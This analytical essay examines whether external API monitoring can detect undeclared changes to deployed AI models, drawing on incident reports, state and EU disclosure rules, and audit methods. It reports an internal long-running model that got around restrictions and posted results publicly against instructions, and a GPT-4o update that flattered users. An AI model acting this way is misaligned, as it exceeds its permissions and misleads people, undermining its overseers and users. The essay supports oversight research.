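Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that serve Claude. The first began on 5 August 2025, when the router started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). The fault initially affected 0.8 percent of requests. On 29 August, a routine change meant to spread traffic across servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August.

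Short requests were among those that went astray, so a monitor's test queries could have gone to the wrong servers too. If the router assigns each request at random and a fault affects a share *p* of them, the chance that *n* requests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for 3 requests, for 15 (one standard B3IT check) and for 24 (a day of hourly requests):

| Share affected | 3 requests | 15 requests | 24 requests | Requests needed for a 95% chance of meeting the fault |
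|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 59% | 7% | 1.5% | 18 |
| 1% | 97% | 86% | 79% | 299 |
| 0.8% | 98% | 89% | 82% | 373 |
| 0.18% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 1,663 |

The last row is the peak share on Amazon Bedrock, which also sells access to Claude. On Google Cloud's service, the share stayed below 0.0004 percent, or 1 request in 250,000. An auditor who sent 15 requests an hour there for a year would see the fault less than once on average.

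Even an auditor whose requests reached the wrong servers might not have detected the fault. Suppose the auditor was watching a border input, on which two tokens tie, and the wrong servers always broke the tie in favor of the same token. In the worst hour, that token's share of replies would have risen from 50 to 58 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, the auditor would have needed about 600 replies from before the fault and 600 from that hour. When the fault began, only 0.8 percent of requests went to the wrong servers, so the token's share would have risen only to 50.4 percent, and the auditor would have needed about 245,000 replies from each period. These figures may be optimistic, because Anthropic doesn't explain how the wrong servers altered the replies.

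The other two faults began in late August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few people who asked a question in English saw Thai characters in the middle of the reply. A test that treats any previously unseen token as a sign of change could have caught this fault from a single bad reply, but most replies were normal.

The third fault sometimes made the software drop the most probable token. Border inputs are poorly suited to catching this because if one of two tied tokens disappears, the model gives the other, which the auditor has already recorded as normal. A prompt with one overwhelmingly likely answer would work better, since any other answer would stand out, but B3IT discards such prompts during its search. The fault also appeared only with certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

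Anthropic's own tests also missed the faults. The company explains that its evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after complaints became more frequent. On 12 September it announced on its status page, in an entry titled *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. It published the full report on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

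The fix was also an update. Anthropic replaced the faulty method of picking out the most probable tokens with an exact one, and warned in a footnote to its report that this may slightly change which tokens Claude selects from.

### When users stay on the same server

The formula above assumes that the router assigns each request independently, but Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, later requests in the exchange were likely to go there too.

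In the extreme case, the provider ties each account permanently to one server. If 16 percent of accounts are on faulty servers, an auditor with one account has an 84 percent chance of never reaching a faulty server, no matter how many requests the auditor sends. That chance falls to 50 percent with four accounts and 1.5 percent with 24.

An auditor whose requests reach a faulty server will see the full effect of the change. That makes the change easier to detect, but the auditor could wrongly conclude that it affects every customer.

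The routing fault affected users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, unevenly. About 30 percent of the people who used it during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A monitor that started a new conversation with each request might have had its requests assigned to servers more randomly, since Anthropic mentions requests sticking to the same server only for follow-ups.

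### Changes to a chatbot that leave the API alone

All three changes to Grok altered its instructions. In February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), an xAI employee added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. Users found the line by reading the prompt, which xAI lets them see, and the company removed the line.

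On 14 May, someone changed the prompt of xAI's Grok bot, which replies to posts on X, so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, even in replies to unrelated posts. xAI called the change unauthorized in a statement the next day, which VentureBeat reproduces. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change got around xAI's review process, and that the company promised to publish its system prompts so the public could comment on every change.

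A software change in July led Grok to publish antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update on 7 July had added outdated instructions, which made the bot imitate the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. In a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI says the fault was independent of the language model behind Grok.

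A monitor that called Grok through the API would therefore probably have reached the same model without the bad instructions. Even a perfectly sensitive test of the xAI endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tracked could not have caught a change that existed only in the bot on X. To catch the July change, an auditor would have had to post tests on X and ask the bot to reply.

These changes were also brief. An auditor who tested the bot once a day would have had a two-in-three chance of catching the 16-hour window in July. Even then, the B3IT field study would have excluded the result, because it counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. The logprob study compared each day's readings with the next day's. At most 16 of the 24 later readings could have come from the altered bot, so the measured gap would have been at most two-thirds of the real one.

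Reading the prompt worked better for the February change than any statistical test could have, because it gave users the exact wording of the new line. But a published prompt is useful only if it contains everything the model receives. xAI traced the July fault to code upstream of the bot, which someone reading the published prompt might not have seen.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to a model's weights. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce this sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

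OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. It later acknowledged that its release notes contained too little information about the changes, and promised to announce even subtle changes in future.

API monitoring could have caught this update only by querying the right model name. A dated snapshot of GPT-4o was not supposed to change. The alias "chatgpt-4o-latest", which Kirgis and colleagues later tested, seems from its name to have pointed to the model used in ChatGPT, but OpenAI's account of the incident covers only ChatGPT, so it doesn't confirm that the alias received the update.

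The timing would have made detection harder because the new version was fully in place for about three days, too short to meet the B3IT study's four-day rule. An auditor who waited several days to confirm an alarm might have found the old version back in service, though the switch back could have set off a second alarm.

The update had also passed OpenAI's review. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

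Outside tests can also fail to measure flattery. An auditor who followed up an alarm with Kaplan's three sets of questions would not have measured it. The conversations that Kirgis and colleagues used to study delusions would have been better suited to testing this update.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A comparable case from 2026 shows how a product can get worse while the API stays the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three overlapping changes to Claude Code:

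- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for answers. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made the deletion happen again at every turn, until a fix on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt asking for less wordy answers. Together with other prompt changes, this made the code worse, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

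According to the company, neither the API nor the weights were affected. A monitor on the API would have correctly reported no change throughout, but a regulator would have been wrong to conclude from that that programmers were still getting the same service.

Complaints were hard to interpret because each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic began looking into them in early March. At first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, or reproduce the problems in its evaluations or its own use of the tool.

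The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested medium effort before switching the tool to it, and found only slightly worse results on most tasks, with much shorter waits. But users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent.

An outside auditor would have had to run Claude Code itself on a fixed set of programming tasks. This would have cost far more than requesting one token from the API and might still have missed the bug of 26 March.

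### Long tasks, topics and filters

The March bug appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour (Willison, 2026). To catch it, a test would have had to open a session, wait that long, and then continue for several turns. Methods cheap enough for constant monitoring send one short request and stop, so they can't detect this kind of bug.

Some changes may also leave the first token of a reply unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens replies at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which would not affect how a reply begins. They consider such cases rare, since most realistic changes should affect the first token.

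An auditor can miss a change that concerns only one topic if the provider's software adds a line to the system prompt only when it recognizes that topic. Requests about anything else will be unaffected, so the auditor has to guess the topic. If the provider instead adds the line to every request, it will probably shift the model's probabilities slightly for any prompt, even the letter "x", so an unrelated prompt could reveal the change.

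Safety filters cause a similar problem. Suppose a filter scores each prompt from 0 to 1 for dangerous content and blocks those that score above 0.8. If the company raises the limit to 0.9, only prompts that score between 0.8 and 0.9 will get a different result. The letter "x" and a fragment of a Wikipedia article would score close to zero and pass under either limit.

To detect a new limit on which requests a service will answer, an auditor would need to send requests ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous and record which ones the service refuses. Enough of them would have to be near the limit, because requests at either end would give the same result as before. A provider's terms of service may restrict this kind of testing.

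Providers may also limit a change to certain users. OpenAI tries new versions of ChatGPT on a small number of people before a general release. If it gives a new version to 1 percent of accounts, an auditor with one account has a 99 percent chance of missing the trial, and an auditor with 24 accounts still has a 79 percent chance.

### Models used only inside the company

Outside monitoring would miss updates to models that have no public endpoint. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods, which the company had made available to a limited number of staff. During this use, the model sometimes got around restrictions on its actions. OpenAI's evaluations before deployment had not captured this behavior, and the company paused access.

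OpenAI then built new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a system that monitors whole sessions and can stop them. It restored limited access several weeks before it published its account on 20 July, so outsiders could read about the pause and the changes only after the model was back in use.

Against its instructions, the model had posted a result to a public code repository, where outsiders read it and used it in their own work. But they had no endpoint to query and could not have learned from the post that OpenAI later paused or changed the model.

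Safety reviews of internal models matter because a model can cause harm before its public release. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

### What the provider allows

An endpoint that an auditor can reach today may become harder to monitor. After OpenAI set a 16-token minimum for GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter in September 2025, researchers' one-token requests returned only an error message.

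The auditor could respond by requesting 16 tokens and using only the first. For B3IT, with 15 requests an hour at GPT-4.1 prices, this would raise the yearly cost from $2.20 to about $26. That is still affordable for one endpoint, but monitoring 500 endpoints would cost about $13,000 a year instead of $1,100. The auditor could also have switched to OpenAI's own API, which had no such minimum, after collecting a new reference there.

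The loss of logprobs would be more serious, because the auditor would have to change methods. If a provider stopped returning logprobs the day it updated the model, an auditor who had used only logprob tracking would have nothing to compare with the new replies. On endpoints that support both methods, the auditor could prevent this gap by running B3IT as well before the change.

All of these tests also depend on the provider handling the auditor's requests like anyone else's, but a provider could recognize test queries and treat them differently.

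## What are developers obliged to disclose about updates, and what do they disclose?

An auditor who detects a change can call it undeclared only if some rule required the provider to declare it. The rules differ in which changes they cover and whom the provider must tell. If a provider reports an update to a regulator in confidence, it has declared the update, but outsiders monitoring the model may still detect a change that no published information explains.

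The European Union and three US states have rules that bear on updates to the most capable models:

| Rule | Which changes count | Whom the developer tells | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those that put the model's documentation out of date | The EU's AI Office, on request, and businesses that build on the model | No notice of each update |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Those that seriously weaken the developer's case that the risks are acceptable | The AI Office | A summary, where managing the risks calls for one |
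| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | New and "substantially modified" frontier models | The public | Yes, by the time of release |
| The same three state laws | No list of changes; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for models in internal use | A state agency | No |

### The European rules

The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) to keep their technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request.

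The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under the July 2025 text, a developer whose model poses a systemic risk sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The developer has to update the report if a later change seriously weakens the report's argument that the risks are acceptable. Further training, new tools or more computation for each answer could all do this. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the updated report before releasing the change.

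Abraham and Bucknall object that these frameworks use words such as "material" and "substantial" without making clear when a developer must disclose an update or repeat its tests. The European Commission's guidelines give a rough threshold for a substantial modification, based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning and can't cover changes to a system prompt, which require no training.

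### The three state laws

Only California's law is in force so far. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and rewrote it in 2026. The original did not require a public report on each model, but the new version adds this requirement, taken from California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties start in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

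The central duty has almost the same wording in California's law (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer.

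The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. The laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A system card can serve as the report. The report doesn't have to include the identifier that customers use to call the model, so an outsider may not be able to tell which endpoint a fully compliant report describes.

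None of the three laws defines "substantially modified." Each requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification needs a report. A developer could choose a lenient test that excludes most updates, but the test is public, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A bill analysis by the California Legislature puts the state's maximum penalty at $1 million.

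Developers would probably not have had to report several of the incidents described earlier. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users changed the model itself, but OpenAI expected the effects to be subtle, and flattery is far from the legal definition of catastrophic risk. The faults in Grok and Claude Code came from instructions, settings and surrounding software. The laws refer to a modified version of a *model*, which they define by its training, so a new system prompt or routing rule probably doesn't count as one.

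Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. An unauthorized modification counts as such an incident on its own only if it affects the weights and leads to death or injury. The unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt would have met neither condition.

The laws also don't cover most of the companies whose services triggered alarms in the field studies. Under New York's law, a company that only hosts models developed by others is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California and Illinois define the term in much the same way. Inference hosts accounted for most of the changes in the logprob study, and these laws would not have required transparency reports from them for any of those changes.

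### Declared to the state but not to the public

All three states require large developers to send a government agency summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments for models used internally, normally every three months. An earlier version of California's bill would have made these assessments public. Lawmakers removed that requirement and made the summaries confidential, according to the Legislature's analysis.

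These summaries could help a state learn about models that outsiders can't query, such as the long-running internal model that OpenAI paused access to in 2026. However, they cover risk assessments, so a developer could update an internal model many times between two summaries without listing the updates.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a "disclosure statement," but it contains only details such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) shows that New York will publish a list of the companies that have filed one, but the list won't help anyone find out whether a model has changed.

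Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format and, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must check their compliance, including whether they report substantially modified models as required.

### How the scorecard works

The laws set a minimum, and many providers publish more. Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, which they published in August 2026, measures what nine first-party providers and seven inference hosts disclose. It asks 29 questions about each first-party provider, covering:

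- version names
- changelogs
- differences between the chatbot and the API
- retirement of old models
- links between safety evaluations and released versions
- settings that help repeat an experiment
- support for outside monitoring

One person scored all nine providers, using public documents and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a passage of evidence. The evidence fills more than 270 rows. Where the current documentation was insufficient or had changed, the researchers consulted archived copies from up to a year earlier. When every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting the result.

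A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores and whether the rater had treated similar evidence consistently. This may have caught mistakes, but the co-author didn't score the providers independently, so it is unknown how often two raters would disagree. A gap of a point or two between providers may therefore mean little.

The average score was 16.4 out of 37:

| Provider | Points | Share of applicable points | Terms that may restrict testing |
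|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% | Ban on competing uses |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% | Explicit ban on benchmarking |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% | Ban on competing uses |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% | Ban on competing uses |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5% | None counted |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5% | Ban on competing uses |
| xAI | 15 | 40.5% | Ban on competing uses |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% | None counted |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% | None counted |

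Cohere and AI21 could earn at most 35 points because the two questions about chatbots didn't apply to them. By percentage, Cohere scored slightly higher than OpenAI. Meta's low score may be partly due to limited access, since its API was in preview or had a waiting list for part of the study.

The total score is a poor guide to whether a provider announces its updates, because a provider could gain more points by keeping old models available for a long time than by describing every change to its current ones. The questions about retiring old models are worth up to 12 points, since three of them award up to 3 points each for long notice or support periods, while the five questions about changelogs are worth 5 points in total.

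### What the providers disclose

The answers to individual questions are more informative:

| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a name that customers can pin to a fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Describes behavior changes in individual versions | 3 or 4 of 9 |
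| Lists the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Points out safety-related changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| States which snapshot its chatbot uses | 0 of 7 |
| Lets an outsider link an API response to the evaluation of the served version | 0 of 9 |

(The paper gives the figure for behavior changes as "four of nine" in words and 3/9 in its scoring code.)

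Most providers announce new models and prices, but far fewer describe changes to models already in use. Of the seven providers with a chatbot, only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog. An auditor who detects a change in another company's chatbot may have no developer notice to compare it with, even if that company records API changes carefully.

Anthropic is the only provider that names the snapshot it evaluated, but its report also covers other versions. For some dangerous capabilities, the report gives the highest score among several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate the worst case, but customers can't treat those scores as measurements of the released model.

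Six of the seven inference hosts met three of the four criteria, and Fireworks met two. Only Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it serves each model, so the other five hosts that met three criteria missed only that one. An auditor could use the precision to explain many of the shifts that monitors detect.

Replicate, another host, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and lets customers keep calling older versions. Customers see the hash that Replicate reports, but they need something like trusted hardware to confirm that the machine ran the matching files. Abraham and Bucknall therefore go too far when they conclude that an evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the deployment is bit-for-bit identical. The hash still makes Replicate's claim about which files it ran precise, which would help an auditor with access to the servers.

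The scorecard rates what companies publish and can't show how many updates they leave out. A company may publish a detailed changelog that omits some changes, or have no changelog and make no changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest measuring the "coverage gap" in future, the share of deployed versions without a changelog entry. If a monitor found ten new versions and the changelog listed six of them, the gap would be 40 percent. The calculation would leave out any version the monitor missed.

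### What a version page promises

Providers' own pages support the scorecard's main finding but suggest that some of its scores need qualification. A provider earns credit if customers can pin a version that will not silently change. But a pinned name may fix only the weights, as it does for Anthropic's models, so a provider can earn this credit and still change the software around the model.

The naming rules can confuse even specialists. Abraham and Bucknall cite "claude-sonnet-4-6" as an example of an alias in one passage, although Anthropic describes it as a fixed snapshot. Elsewhere they correctly state that names from that generation onward refer to fixed versions.

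The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The researchers consulted many of the documents in May 2026. In September, OpenAI published a dated notice that described a behavior change in models already on sale, an image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

A developer's notice about a model may not apply when another company hosts it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock planned to keep serving it until 10 September. On Azure, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Someone trying to explain why a test detected a change on Azure would therefore need Microsoft's notices as well as OpenAI's.

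Customers also need different information than regulators do. Chishti and colleagues observe that release notes describe general improvements and rarely mention what has gotten worse. They propose that each customer write down what its software requires from the model, test each new version against those requirements, and adopt it only if it passes. For example, a company might require more than 95 percent of generated database code to pass its tests and all structured data to follow the right format.

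Customers would have to set such limits carefully because the models' outputs vary randomly. A model that passes 97 percent of the time would still miss the 95 percent target in about 18 percent of 100-test runs. The method also works only if the customer can stay on the old version while testing the new one, which isn't possible if the provider changes an alias or a safety classifier without warning.

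### Three triggers for disclosure

To replace vague terms such as "material change," Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores move past a limit, refusals change significantly, or a new dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Behavioral drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift past a limit | Update the model's documentation |
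| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, classifiers, document search, routing, tools, computation budget or tokenizer | Record the change in a log within a fixed time |

The component trigger would cover many changes that current rules miss, including the edits to Grok's prompt and Anthropic's decision to lower the default reasoning effort in Claude Code. It would be easy to apply because any such change would qualify, whether or not the provider had measured an effect on behavior. However, the provider would have to know that it had changed something, so the trigger would not cover a fault that nobody at the company has noticed.

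The drift trigger is the easiest to check from outside, since an auditor could run a similar set of prompts. It could have caught the GPT-4o update of April 2025 if the prompts had included conversations in which users sought approval. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a provider might tune its models to behave consistently on the official prompts while letting their behavior change on others. Replacing the prompts regularly, or letting trusted testers keep some of them secret, would make this harder.

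The proposal's list of components doesn't include the weights. A provider would have to log a one-word edit to a system prompt, but it could fine-tune a model or store it at lower precision without logging anything if the effects stayed below the other two limits. Adding the weights to the list would require providers to log these changes too. The proposal's numerical limits are only illustrations, so regulators would still have to decide how much drift matters.

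### Terms of service and outside testing

Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine first-party providers may also discourage outside testing. Cohere's terms forbid using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes." The other five restrict the use of their services to develop or support competing products, and a company could try to apply that restriction to benchmarking. Together AI's terms also prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking."

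These two kinds of clause probably pose different risks to an academic researcher, because a university that monitors an API isn't obviously building a competing product. The scorecard nevertheless gives both a zero. Counting only explicit bans would reduce the number from six providers to one.

In the one case of enforcement the paper describes, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause of this kind. News reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But the two companies are direct competitors, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university or a regulator. Several research groups have published tests of commercial APIs, so the terms don't seem to have stopped such work altogether. They may still deter researchers who can't risk a legal dispute or the loss of an account they need for other work.

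Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbor, a rule that would protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period.

If the protection required auditors to notify the provider, notice after testing would be safer, because advance notice would help the provider recognize the auditor's requests and treat them differently. A strict ban on commercial aims could exclude paid auditors, including the ones that Illinois will require. The rule would also have to stop providers from closing a tester's account, because an auditor without an account could not send requests, even if protected from lawsuits.

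### The case against disclosing every change

A duty to disclose every change would require companies to pay for more testing and record-keeping, and Abraham and Bucknall expect them to resist the loss of flexibility. It would also cover the many versions that providers try out on small groups of users, some of which are soon discarded. Some details of providers' routing and prompts may be trade secrets, although a log could record the date and type of a change without revealing its contents.

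Speed matters most when a provider needs to fix something dangerous. If OpenAI had needed approval or a completed report before it could start correcting the flattering version of GPT-4o, users would have had that version for longer. The proposed capability trigger could cause this kind of delay, because a fix that makes a model refuse many more dangerous requests is a significant change in refusals. Regulators could avoid the delay by letting providers release urgent fixes first and complete the evaluation afterward.

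Disclosing a security fix immediately can also be risky. Suppose a provider discovers that a certain phrasing gets around its filter for questions about weapons. It can fix its own API the same day, but another company that sells access to the model may need a week. A detailed notice on the first day would show attackers what to try on that company's service.

The state laws let developers redact their published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

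A disclosure log could work in a similar way. The provider could give a regulator the full details at once but publish only the date, the model's name and a note that a safety filter had changed. It could publish the rest after every service had installed the fix. Even the short entry might alert attackers to a change that cheap monitors often miss, and prompt them to probe the filter. In such cases, the regulator could allow a brief delay before publication and still have a record that the provider declared the update on the first day.

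## Can auditors and regulators use monitoring to check that every update was declared and reviewed?

Monitoring can reveal updates missing from a developer's update register, which is its own list of updates and the review each one received. Monitoring can't prove that the register is complete or show whether anyone reviewed an update. To check that every update was declared and reviewed, an auditor has to combine alarms from outside monitoring with the company's internal records.

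### Why an auditor needs evidence from outside the register

Suppose a register lists 12 updates in a year and an auditor finds a proper review for each one. The review rate appears to be 100 percent, but if the developer also made four updates that it neither registered nor reviewed, the true rate is 75 percent. Checking the 12 entries more carefully wouldn't reveal this, because the four missing updates aren't among them.

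Financial auditors have the same problem with unpaid bills. Checking the bills in a company's accounts won't reveal one the company left out, so auditors also start from outside documents, such as suppliers' statements, and look in the accounts for each bill listed there.

For model updates, the outside documents can be a monitor's alarms, customer complaints or employee reports. The EU's AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An employee could report an update too small for any monitor to detect.

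### The matching procedure

An auditor could check a register in five steps:

1. Choose the endpoints, the alarm rule and the rule for matching alarms to register entries before monitoring begins.
2. Record the alarms without seeing the register.
3. Match each alarm to a register entry by endpoint and date.
4. Ask the developer to explain every alarm that has no match.
5. Inspect the review records for every update, including any found in step 4.

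The auditor has to fix the rules in advance, or they could pick an alarm rule that gives the result they expect. Dima and colleagues note that repeated testing is especially likely to produce false alarms when researchers haven't planned their tests beforehand. The plan should also include a control, such as an open model that the auditor runs unchanged on their own server. Any alarm on the control is false, so the auditor can use it to estimate roughly how many false alarms to expect elsewhere.

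The auditor shouldn't see the register while recording alarms. Someone who knows that the developer updated a model on 3 March may count a borderline reading on 4 March as an alarm, which would make the monitor seem better at catching updates than it is. The developer shouldn't see the alarms until it has handed over the register. Otherwise, it could add the missing entries. To rule this out, the developer could send the auditor a hash of the register every day. If it later backdated an entry, the register would no longer match the earlier hashes.

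An auditor who matches alarms to entries by date has to allow a window of several days, because a monitor may take several days to confirm a change and a developer may release an update gradually. If the window runs from one day before each entry to five days after it, 12 entries can cover 84 days, or 23 percent of the year. A false alarm on a random day would then have up to a 23 percent chance of matching an entry. With one entry a week, the windows would cover the whole year and every alarm would have a match.

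A developer could fill its register with vague entries, such as "routine maintenance", that could seem to explain any alarm. To prevent this, the auditor can require each entry to name the endpoint, the type of change, and the start and end of the release. The auditor can then check whether that change could have caused the alarm.

An alarm that doesn't match a declared update may have an innocent explanation, such as new processors, an unnoticed fault, or an update that set off two alarms, one when the developer released it and another when the developer withdrew it. The auditor should ask for evidence of the explanation, such as the deployment log, which the developer's software updates whenever a new version goes into service.

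The last step, checking that each update was reviewed, depends entirely on the company's records, because an auditor cannot tell from a model's outputs whether a review took place. For each update, the auditor needs to know which version the developer tested, what the tests found, who approved the release and whether they approved it beforehand. If the record includes a hash of the tested version, the auditor can compare it with the hash in the deployment log.

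The auditor also needs to know what the developer counts as a review, because a developer could mark an update as "reviewed" after a ten-minute check. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers decide for themselves what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these decisions.

### A worked example

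Suppose an auditor monitors one endpoint for a year. The register lists 12 updates, the monitor raises 15 alarms, and 11 of the alarms match an entry:

| | In the register | Not in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 11 | 4 |
| No alarm | 1 | Unknown |

The developer has to explain four alarms. The auditor should also ask about the registered update that caused no alarm. It may have been too small for the monitor to detect, or the developer may never have released it.

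The number of updates that both the register and the monitor missed is unknown. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from similar information, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If most of the second batch have marks, the first batch probably included most of the fish in the lake.

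Here the register is the first catch and the alarms are the second. With *R* register entries, *A* alarms and *M* matches, the estimated number of updates is

N = R × A / M = 12 × 15 / 11 ≈ 16.4

The monitor caught 11 of the 12 declared updates, or 92 percent. If it caught undeclared updates at the same rate, the four unmatched alarms imply about 4.4 undeclared updates, for a total of 16.4 with the 12 declared ones. The register and the alarms together account for 16, so about 0.4 of an update would be missing from both.

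This looks reassuring, but the estimate is fragile. Twelve updates are too few to measure the monitor's catch rate well, and 11 out of 12 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 62 percent to nearly 100 percent. The method also assumes that every alarm is real and that the monitor catches declared and undeclared updates equally often. The table shows what happens when these assumptions fail:

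| False alarms among the four | Share of undeclared updates caught | Undeclared updates | All updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 4.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 92% | 1.1 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 92% | 0 | 12 |
| 0 | 50% | 8 | 20 |
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 32 |
| 3 | 20% | 5 | 17 |

False alarms make the estimate too high. If all four unmatched alarms are false, there is no evidence of any undeclared update.

The estimate is too low if undeclared updates are smaller than declared ones, which seems likely. A developer is more likely to register a new model version than a small adjustment to a filter, and a monitor is more likely to detect the new version. If the monitor detects only a fifth of undeclared updates, four real alarms imply 20 undeclared updates.

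In the last row, the two errors nearly cancel, so the original estimate of 16.4 is close to the true total of 17. But an auditor who reported 16.4 would have treated three false alarms as updates and missed four real updates.

The auditor can measure some of these quantities. The control gives a rough false-alarm rate. The auditor could measure the catch rate for small updates by having the developer make a series of small changes to a private test endpoint, on dates that the monitoring team doesn't know. If the monitor caught 20 out of 20, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 86 percent of changes of that kind. The result wouldn't apply to other kinds of change.

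The four unmatched alarms are more useful than the estimate because the auditor can investigate each one. The estimate is mainly a warning that other updates may be missing.

### What silence is worth

A monitor that raises no alarms also provides some information. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years of monitoring OpenAI's models. If detectable changes occur independently at a constant rate of λ per endpoint-year, the probability of seeing none in *t* endpoint-years is

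P = exp(−λt)

With *t* at 6.9, this probability falls to 5 percent when λ is about 0.43, so the 95 percent upper limit is about 0.43 detectable changes per endpoint-year. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one alarm.

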